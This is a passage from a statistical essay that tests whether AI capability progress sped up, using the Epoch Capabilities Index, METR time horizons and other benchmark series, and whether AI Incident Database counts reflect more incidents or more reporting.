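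They compare the broken line with a single line using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and a similar measure called AIC, for which lower is better. The broken line lowers AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Across 2,000 resampled frontiers, it has the lower AIC in 90% and the lower BIC in about 80%.

The evidence that progress sped up seems stronger than the evidence for when it did. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, entirely above 1, but the interval for the date of the break covers 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024.

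These comparisons assume independent errors, which is doubtful here. Refitting both models to Epoch's 17 points, a calculation that is not in Epoch's analysis, reproduces its slopes and gives residual sums of squares of 237 for the single line and 138 for the broken one. The advantage in AIC is then

$$17\log\frac{237}{138}-4\approx5.2$$

The advantage would disappear if the 17 points carried only as much information as 7 independent ones, which would happen if the errors were AR(1) with a coefficient of only a little over 0.4. The residuals come in runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 6 and 5 points above the fitted line, and the next three models are all about 2 points below it.

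Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is close to the break, has a score of 132.3 and a May 2024 date in the data, but the September 2026 table lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The 132.3 score probably belongs to the September version. Replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes little difference. The best break moves to about 1 May 2024, and the slopes become 8.1 and 16.2.

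A broken line is also only one possible shape for the trend, and the analysis does not compare it with a smooth curve. The April 2026 report does, and finds that several accelerating curves fit about as well as the best model.

### Six points a year, or eleven

Epoch's second account uses two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The lines need not meet, so the level can jump and the slope can change. With the September 2026 data, Epoch AI gets a slope of 6 points a year from 10 non-reasoning models and 14 points a year from 13 reasoning models.

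The remaining calculations from the September table are not Epoch's. They use ordinary least squares, with time $t$ in days and 365.25 days to the year:

$$\hat b=\frac{\sum(t_i-\bar t)(Y_i-\bar Y)}{\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

The last two columns give each non-reasoning model's distance from the line, first with all ten models in the fit and then without GPT-4.

| Model | Release date | Day | Score | Distance, all ten | Distance, without GPT-4 |
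| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 0 | 126.19 | +3.2 | +9.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 352 | 126.51 | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 392 | 127.61 | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 | 128.80 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 464 | 130.00 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 Sep 2024 | 560 | 132.69 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 Oct 2024 | 588 | 134.29 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
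| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 Dec 2024 | 638 | 135.16 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (new) | 5 Feb 2025 | 694 | 135.80 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 716 | 137.63 | +2.1 | +0.3 |

With all ten models, the slope is 7,042.3/402,130 = 0.01751 points a day, or 6.4 a year. Without GPT-4, it is 4,209.8/142,920 = 0.02946 points a day, or 10.8 a year.

GPT-4 has this much influence because no other model enters the frontier while it leads the index. Its lead lasted about a year, longer than any model's since, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) points out. GPT-4 alone contributes 58% of the sum in the denominator.

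With the reasoning slope at 14.2, progress sped up by a factor of 2.2 if the comparison starts with GPT-4, but by only 1.3 if it starts with Claude 3 Opus.

Leaving out GPT-4 gives a much better fit, but it doesn't show that 10.8 was the normal pace before reasoning models. The better-fitting line would put GPT-4 at 116, ten points below its actual score. GPT-4 was a leap, other developers took a year to catch up, and then progress was quick. A window that opens in February 2024 covers only that last, quick period.

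The jump between the two groups depends much less on this choice. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the ten-model line and 4.9 above the nine-model line. A one-off gain of about five points is therefore better established than the size of the change in slope.

### Thirteen reasoning models

| Model | Release date | Day | Score | Distance from line |
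| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 0 | 136.64 | −0.66 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.67 | +1.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | 144.63 | −0.43 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 216 | 147.06 | +1.38 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 271 | 147.51 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 329 | 150.00 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 390 | 150.29 | −2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 432 | 153.06 | −1.01 |
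| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 455 | 155.07 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 511 | 156.22 | −0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 539 | 158.55 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 588 | 161.71 | +1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 635 | 162.48 | +0.53 |

The slope is 17,553/452,049 = 0.03883 points a day, or 14.2 a year. The squared distances add up to 14.71, which gives a residual standard deviation of $\sqrt{14.71/11}=1.16$. With independent errors, the standard error of the slope is

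$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{452{,}049}}\times365.25\approx0.63$$

points a year, and the 95% interval runs from 12.8 to 15.6.

We can check whether the errors are independent by estimating their lag-one autocorrelation. Multiplying each distance by the next one and adding up the products gives 0.38, and dividing by 14.71 gives an autocorrelation of 0.03. This is close to zero, as expected for independent errors, but with 13 values its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{13}=0.28$, so a 95% interval extends more than 0.5 either way.

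The estimate is also biased downwards, because fitting a line removes some of the slow movement in the errors. For these 13 dates, independent errors would give an autocorrelation of about −0.15 on average, and AR(1) errors with a coefficient of 0.5 would give about 0.20. The observed value is almost exactly halfway between the two, so it doesn't show whether the errors are independent or substantially autocorrelated.

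To see what dependence does to the slope, suppose that the errors are AR(1) from one frontier model to the next, with coefficient $\phi$. Writing $d_i=t_i-\bar t$ and $S=\sum d_i^2$, the variance of the slope is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b)=\frac{\sigma^2}{S}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{12}\phi^k\,\frac{\sum_i d_i\,d_{i+k}}{S}\right]$$

With $\phi=0.5$ the bracket is 2.06, which multiplies the standard error by 1.43. Dependent errors also leave smaller residuals, so the estimate of the error variance $\sigma^2$ divides the sum of squares by 8.25 instead of 11. The two corrections together raise the standard error to 1.04, and a rough 95% interval becomes 11.9 to 16.5.

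The same calculation for the nine non-reasoning models after GPT-4 shows how secure the smaller speed-up is:

| Coefficient $\phi$ | Standard error, 13 reasoning models | Standard error, 9 non-reasoning models | Difference of 3.4 points a year, in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.94 | 2.1 |

Even without GPT-4, the slopes differ by more than two standard errors for any coefficient up to about 0.7. That is decent evidence of some acceleration on this scale, but this comparison doesn't account for errors that tilt a whole line, or for researchers choosing where to split the series after seeing it.

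### What a map of the frontier could show

A full map needs enough models in each window, and SiZer's usual minimum of 5 is hard to meet. Five consecutive reasoning models span 149 to 271 days. With a Gaussian kernel, the smallest bandwidth that meets this minimum is about 85 days in December 2025, when the models are most closely spaced, and about 156 days at the last model, in June 2026. It is about ten months in autumn 2023, in the middle of GPT-4's long lead.

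Separate lines fitted to groups of five models roughly illustrate the smallest windows. The standard errors use the residual standard deviation of 1.16 from the full line and assume independent errors.

| Models | Period | Slope, points a year | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini to o3-pro | Sep 2024 to Jun 2025 | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| o3-pro to GPT-5.2 Pro | Jun to Dec 2025 | 13.5 | 2.8 |
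| GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | Dec 2025 to Jun 2026 | 16.7 | 3.0 |

The last slope is the highest, but the three are well within the noise of one another.

In the top row of a second-derivative map, the window is so wide that all 13 models count equally, which amounts to fitting one quadratic curve to the whole series. The curve's second derivative is 2.6 points a year per year, with a standard error of 2.5, so the point would be green. The fitted slope rises from 11.8 points a year in September 2024 to 16.4 in June 2026, but it would have had to rise by nearly 10 to be significant at the 5% level. The green point is therefore only weak evidence against a recent acceleration, and smaller windows would provide even weaker evidence.

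Serial dependence with a coefficient of 0.5 would turn the entire map grey, removing the little colour it has. The 13 models would then be equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, so the adjusted effective sample size could never reach the 5 needed for colour.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and a changed scale

In the September table, Epoch AI projects that the reasoning line will reach 168.0 on 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, scores 174 in the Epoch data charted by the website Globaia. That score is six points above the projection and almost at the upper limit of the interval.

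That looks like the start of faster progress. If the slope doubled, the frontier would gain an extra 3.5 points in three months, or three residual standard deviations. This agrees with Epoch AI's simulations, in which a two-fold speed-up can be reliably detected within two to three months. But the simulated series have a single clean change of slope, and a one-off jump would also put the next model above the line. Several later models are needed to tell a jump from a speed-up.

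The bigger problem is that 174 and 168 are not on the same scale. Epoch AI switched to a new Bayesian method, by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, on 4 November 2026, according to *Our latest work*. The anchors are still 130 and 150, but GPT-4's score has fallen from 126 in the September table to 122, further below the lower anchor. If scores above 150 have similarly moved further above the upper anchor, part of the six-point gap comes from the new method.

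Such changes can matter as much as the choice of window. Replacing GPT-4's score with 122 in the ten-model fit, and changing nothing else, raises the slope from 6.4 to 8.2 points a year and lowers the speed-up from a factor of 2.2 to 1.7. The other scores will have changed too, so 1.7 is not an estimate of the new ratio. Including Fable 5.2 in a map therefore requires downloading all the scores again, rather than adding one point to the old table.

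### From slopes to safety judgements

Slope ratios from this kind of index are now used in judging risk, because a sudden increase in slope could be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic calculates the ratio by splitting the series at a chosen model and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

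The estimated speed-up depends heavily on which model marks the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope goes from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it goes from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. A slope over two months mostly measures one jump, and SiZer would normally leave such a window grey.

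METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a more thorough attempt in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. According to Globaia, they found that scores on Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

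Other reasonable analysis choices give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, or that other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The range across analysis choices is wider than the interval around the main estimate, much as with GPT-4 in Epoch's table.

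METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The index can't be used to estimate that share, because its slope doesn't show what caused a speed-up.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR considered slopes alongside interviews and data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration, so outside readers cannot tell how much those conclusions depended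 on the slopes.

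## Time horizons, mathematics and WeirdML: do other capability series agree?

A second capability series could help settle whether AI progress has sped up, as long as its errors are unrelated to those in the Epoch index. Epoch AI tested four series in April 2026 and found an acceleration in three. But those three share models, kinds of task and training targets, so they are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

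### Ability in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. For model $j$ and a task that takes people a time $t$, the curve is

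$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta_j\log_2 t$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the probability of success. The probability is one half where the right side is zero, so the horizon $H_j$ satisfies $\log_2H_j=\alpha_j/\beta_j$.

Tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs of the same task therefore add little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, while independent runs would give about 60%.

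Analysts use the logarithm of the horizon because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially. If it doubles every $d$ months, $\log_2H$ rises linearly by $12/d$ a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which means three doublings a year, or an eightfold increase. Acceleration on this scale means that the doubling time is getting shorter, whereas on a scale of plain hours even steady doubling would count as acceleration.

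METR (2026) put the usual error bars on individual values at a factor of about two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. The following calculation of the effect on a slope is not METR's. For five models spread evenly over nine months, with independent errors, the squared distances of their dates from the average date, in years, add up to 0.352. The standard error of the slope is therefore $0.51/\sqrt{0.352}=0.86$ doublings a year, which is too large to tell a doubling time of four months (3 doublings a year) from one of six months (2 a year).

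Time horizons are hardest to measure for the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Going from 5 to 12 hours takes 1.3 doublings, twice as many as the four-month rate predicts, but that excess is smaller than the standard error of the Opus 4.6 estimate alone.

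METR's task suite has too few long tasks. The January 2026 version had 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 (METR, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

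### Eight curves for four series

The April study by Epoch AI asks which of eight curves best predicts each series.

| Series | Contents | First training data end | Acceleration? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to 2022 | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Natural logarithm of the 50% horizon | January 2024 | Yes |
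| Combined mathematics index | Results on single questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding tasks with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | No |

Epoch built the mathematics and WeirdML indices itself, with a formula like the one behind its main index.

Each series has four versions. One includes only record-setting models, and another includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The "daily max" version assigns each day the best score available by then. The "daily interpolated" version takes each day's value from straight lines drawn between successive records.

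In the formulas for the candidate curves, $t$ is time in years and the other letters are constants that the fit determines:

| Curve | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Single line | $a+bt$ |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line or two, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$, with $c\ge0$ |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$, with $c\ge0$ |
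| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$, with $c>0$ |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ |

The last five can only bend upwards when they rise, so the study can detect a slowdown only through the reasoning split or the piecewise line.

To compare the curves, Epoch fits each one to the data up to an early date and predicts the later values. It then adds one observation and repeats the process. The main measure is the root mean square error over the $m$ values in the six months after the training data end:

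$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(Y_i-\hat Y_i\right)^2}$$

Epoch decided in advance to measure prediction errors over six months, and also calculated them for the next point alone and over 3, 9 and 12 months. Predicting later points is a harder test than fitting past data, because a curve that follows the noise usually predicts badly.

The reasoning split did best across the three accelerating series taken together. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual series, so the study does not establish a precise growth rate. A single line did best for WeirdML.

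The six-month periods overlap, so the test rests on less data than the number of predictions suggests. Fewer than four separate periods fit between June 2024 and the study's publication, and only two or three fit for WeirdML. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so the earliest training data for the Epoch index contain no reasoning models from which to estimate a reasoning line.

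Epoch checks the ranking by removing one observation at a time, or one block of 10% of the days in the daily versions. A curve joins the "best-performing" set if it beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer observations, winning a single trial is enough. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique "rather than a formal statistical test", so the results have no false-positive rate. Removing single models also can't reveal an error that all the models share.

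Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is more cautious about the time horizons. Moss fitted a Bayesian model to METR's task results, using four different growth curves. All four fit equally well, including a straight line, which means steady exponential growth. They differ mainly in their forecasts. The 95% interval for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with a straight line, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic.

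The two studies address different questions, since Moss did not compare separate lines for reasoning models. But Epoch also fits METR's published values by unweighted least squares, so a horizon with a very large error bar influences the fit as much as a precise one. Epoch's evidence for acceleration in the time horizons is probably weaker than the prediction errors suggest.

### What daily values fix and what they add

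Interpolating linearly between releases removes a lag in the daily maximum that depends on how often developers release models. Suppose AI improves steadily by 10 points a year. If developers release a model once a year, the best available score lags the underlying trend by 5 points on average. If they start releasing every two months, the average lag drops to 0.8 points. The daily maximum therefore gains an extra 4 points during the change, even though the underlying pace stayed the same.

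They don't remove the advantage of having more models to choose from, which also raises a frontier. An interpolated value depends on the next release, so if an analyst interpolates before cutting off the training data, those data may already contain part of the score that the curve is supposed to predict.

Interpolation also creates serial dependence. The September 2026 table has 13 record-setting reasoning models, released 53 days apart on average. If the models' errors are independent, the interpolated errors have a correlation above 0.999 when they are one day apart and about 0.66 when they are 30 days apart. The 636 daily values contain no more information than the 13 scores, so treating the days as independent makes the standard error of the average daily value almost nine times too small.

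A significance map of daily values would therefore be almost entirely wrong, despite its apparent detail, unless its standard errors allowed for the interpolation. The usual minimum of 5 observations per window would not help, because any five days would satisfy it. Epoch removes whole blocks, which is a sensible response to this problem, but a block of 10% of the days would contain only one or two releases.

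### Comparing the series on a map

*SiZer analysis for the comparison of time series* (Park, Vaughan and colleagues, 2009) describes the map for comparing two series that also appears in Vaughan's own work, and extends it to three or more. With two series, blue means the first smoothed curve is significantly higher, and red means it is significantly lower.

One example compares long-term interest rates in the United States, Canada and Japan over 252 months, after subtracting each country's average. The map for the United States and Canada is red in the late 1980s, when American rates fell while Canadian rates rose. It is purple from about 1993 to 1995, when the two moved closely together.

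For three or more series, Park and colleagues calculate two sets of residuals for each series, one from its own smoothed curve and one from a curve fitted to all the series together. If the trends are the same, the two sets should look alike and the map should be purple. Subtracting one set from the other cancels the observations and leaves only the difference between the two smoothed curves. The method treats the two sets as independent even though they share most of their noise, so the intervals are probably too wide, and a purple map is weak evidence that the trends agree.

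The method would need several changes before it could compare AI series. It tests heights, but we need to know whether the slopes changed together. Heights in different units, such as index points and the logarithm of hours, are also not comparable. Epoch puts its mathematics and WeirdML indices on the scale of the main index by using the same two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. All three indices therefore rise by 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, or 17.7 points a year, by construction, so their matching average slopes over that period are not evidence that the series agree. Changes in slope are still informative, because rescaling cannot create or remove them.

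The method also assumes that every series has equally spaced observations on the same dates. The simulations use 100 values per series, several times the number of record-setting AI models. METR has not measured every important model, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon.

The most doubtful assumption is again that the errors in one series are independent of those in another. If the smoothed curves have variances $V_1$ and $V_2$ and covariance $C$, the variance of their difference is $V_1+V_2-2C$, compared with $V_1+V_2$ under independence. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the true variance is half the assumed one, so the intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as they should be. Real differences would then be missing from the map, and the series would appear to agree more than they do.

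A better approach would pair the results by model. An analyst would put the two series on a common scale, take the difference between the two scores for each model that appears in both, and test whether the differences have a trend. Errors common to both scores then cancel, and the scatter of the differences shows how large the remaining errors are. This would show where the series disagree, but not whether the changes they share are real.

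### How much agreement between series is worth

Suppose that $k$ series measure the same change in slope, with errors of equal size and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two series. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right]$$

so the $k$ series are worth $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent ones:

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 series | Worth of 10 series |
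| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation between series is 0.5, any number of them provides no more evidence than two independent series would. The correlation between the AI series is unknown. Researchers could estimate it roughly by checking whether models that score above the trend in one series also do so in the others.

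The series are likely to be substantially correlated. They contain many of the same models, so an exceptional model affects several of them at once. GPT-4 was so far ahead of its time that it flattens the early line on the Epoch index, and it may well also flatten the early line in METR's data, which includes it. The Epoch index and the mathematics index also share some raw data, because both use FrontierMath results.

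Training also influences several series at once. Epoch AI points out that the three accelerating series concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. That makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. shash42 (2025) adds in *how to game the metr plot* that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, the relevant range in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could train for such tasks without intending to influence the measurement. Part of a rise in several series could then come from the same training effort and be weak evidence of improvement in other abilities.

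Some errors change the slope of a whole series. METR (2026) found that a penalty term in its fitting procedure had made the success curves too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. As with the Epoch index, such an error would not show up in the residuals.

One series is also sometimes used to estimate values in another. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, longer than any task in METR's suite at the time. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but the estimate can't independently confirm the index's results because it is calculated from them.

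### Could the tests have changed instead of the pace?

Critics of these measures suggest that the speed-up in 2024 is partly an artefact of the tests. New benchmarks appeared in large numbers at about the same time as reasoning models, and many test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If reasoning models are especially good at such tasks, adding these benchmarks gives those strengths more weight in a general index. The index would then rise faster even if progress on a fixed mix of abilities had not sped up.

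The argument takes a different form for time horizons. METR's suite joins a set of short software tasks to collections of longer ones. Success on a long task may respond more sharply to an improvement in the model. Suppose that a task consists of $m$ steps and the model gets each step right with probability $s$, so that it completes the task with probability $s^m$. Raising $s$ from 90% to 95% has these effects:

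| Steps | Success before | Success after | Increase in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 1.40 |

The same improvement changes the log-odds almost twice as much on the longer task. METR fits a single curve across all lengths, so steady progress could appear to speed up as models move from short tasks to long ones. The mathematics index has a similar weakness, because only one of its main components, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024.

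This argument would also explain why WeirdML shows no acceleration, since it is a single benchmark with no join between old and new tests. Epoch suggests another reason, that developers had not trained models for the benchmark's unusual restrictions. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected. WeirdML's straight line fits all three explanations equally well.

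Nguyen and Fithian provide the best evidence against an artefact in the time horizons, although it answers only part of the argument. They replaced METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time by a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so human time hardly predicts how difficult these tasks are for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The affected models have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and date from the GPT-4 era, which analysts use as the baseline for the later speed-up.

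Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time, and their estimates matched METR's series almost exactly after rescaling ($R^2=0.996$). The shape of METR's curve therefore doesn't depend on that conversion. But their estimates use the same tasks and assume that success rates rise equally sharply with ability on every task. If they rise more sharply on long tasks, the estimates would have the same bend as METR's curve.

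Another reply is that errors in the human times have little effect on the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertain times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, even though counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, METR's times for long tasks would be too short for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than the published figure.

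A response to shash42's criticism points to six years of growth and to similar exponential trends in other datasets. Those are good reasons to believe in exponential growth, but steady exponential growth is a straight line on the logarithmic scale, so it doesn't imply acceleration.

METR's public data would allow a more direct test. An analyst could group the tasks by length and, for each group, plot and fit the log-odds of success against the models' release dates. If the speed-up comes only from joining short and long tasks, each group should follow a straight line, with steeper lines for longer tasks. If models really began to improve faster in 2024, each group's line should bend at about that time. Groups in which nearly all models fail or nearly all succeed would be of little use, so the test might depend on a fairly narrow range of task lengths.

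Even a clear bend would only show faster progress on tasks like METR's. Series based on other kinds of work would be more informative, and so far they look different. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from one point in time, so they don't show how fast such abilities are improving.

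Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons predicted from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not change the growth rate, but OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend. Four months is too short to establish a separate trend, but a longer series of internal usage data would be a better check on the 2024 acceleration than another coding or mathematics benchmark.

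## The AI Incident Database: do more reports mean more incidents?

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which AI reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. This 55% increase is too large to be due to chance if incidents are independent of one another. But the database's editors decide where and when to look for incidents, so the count can change even if AI causes harm just as often as before.

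### How an event becomes a record

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which encourages people to do so when they are unsure whether an event qualifies. Editors then apply the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. A useful test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Hypothetical risks, wrong answers that nobody relied on and ordinary service outages usually don't qualify.

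An incident is an event, and a report is a source about it, such as a news article or a court filing. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted over 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports, about four reports per incident. A tenth article about the same robotaxi crash doesn't raise the incident count, but wider coverage makes an editor more likely to hear about a crash at all.

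Three dates matter for each incident, and they can be years apart: when the event happened, when the first report came out and when an editor created the record. Police in Maryland arrested the wrong person in June 2021, allegedly because of a facial recognition match, but an editor didn't create the record until sometime between May and July 2026. The chart of reporting lags listed in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* covers only the gap between the event and the first report, so it leaves out any delay between the first report and the record.

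The event date can be a guess. If editors can't establish when the harm occurred, they use the date of a lawsuit, a recall or the first public report. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family.

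### Adapting the map to counts

If incidents are independent random events, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is then 10 for a count of 100 and 20 for a count of 400. An ordinary significance map assumes the same noise throughout, so for a rising count it would overstate the noise in the early years and understate it in the later ones.

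The repair is simple. The estimated slope is still a weighted sum of the observations, $\hat\beta_1=\sum_i w_iY_i$, but its variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1)=D\sum_i w_i^2\,\mu_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the expected count at time $i$, which the analyst estimates from the smoothed curve. $D$ is the overdispersion, which is 1 for independent events. The formula assumes that counts in different periods are independent. If they aren't, their covariances have to go in as before.

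An analyst with ordinary SiZer software can instead map $2\sqrt{Y_i}$, which has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt D$ for any expected count that isn't very small.

There is also a version of SiZer based on local likelihood, which *Advanced Distribution Theory for Significance in Scale Space* (2025) credits to Li and Marron in 2005. For counts, local likelihood fits a straight line to the logarithm of the expected count. At each date $i_0$, it chooses $a$ and $b$ to maximise

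$$\sum_i K_h(i-i_0)\left[Y_i\left(a+b(i-i_0)\right)-e^{a+b(i-i_0)}\right]$$

The slope $b$ is then a growth rate, which is probably what most people want to know about incidents. Khismatullina and Vogt's multiscale test for epidemic counts also allows for overdispersion, but it compares several series instead of testing whether a single series rises.

### From 233 to 362

The following tests are not from the AI Index or the database. The difference between the two years is 129 incidents. If both counts are Poisson, the variance of the difference is the sum of the counts, so

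$$z=\frac{362-233}{\sqrt{362+233}}=\frac{129}{24.4}=5.3$$

The rise is 5.3 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. With overdispersion $D$, it is $5.3/\sqrt D$ standard errors, which is below 1.96 once $D$ exceeds $(5.29/1.96)^2\approx7.3$.

This test works with two numbers only because it takes the noise level from the Poisson model. A SiZer map would colour a window with two observations grey, meaning that it has too little data to assess a trend.

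Is an overdispersion of 7.3 plausible? That depends on where it comes from. Suppose that records arrive in independent clusters of size $s$, for example because one investigation turns up several cases. Then

$$D=\frac{E[s^2]}{E[s]}$$

To reach 7.3, half of all records would have to come in clusters of 13 or 14 while the rest arrive one at a time, which seems like a lot of clustering.

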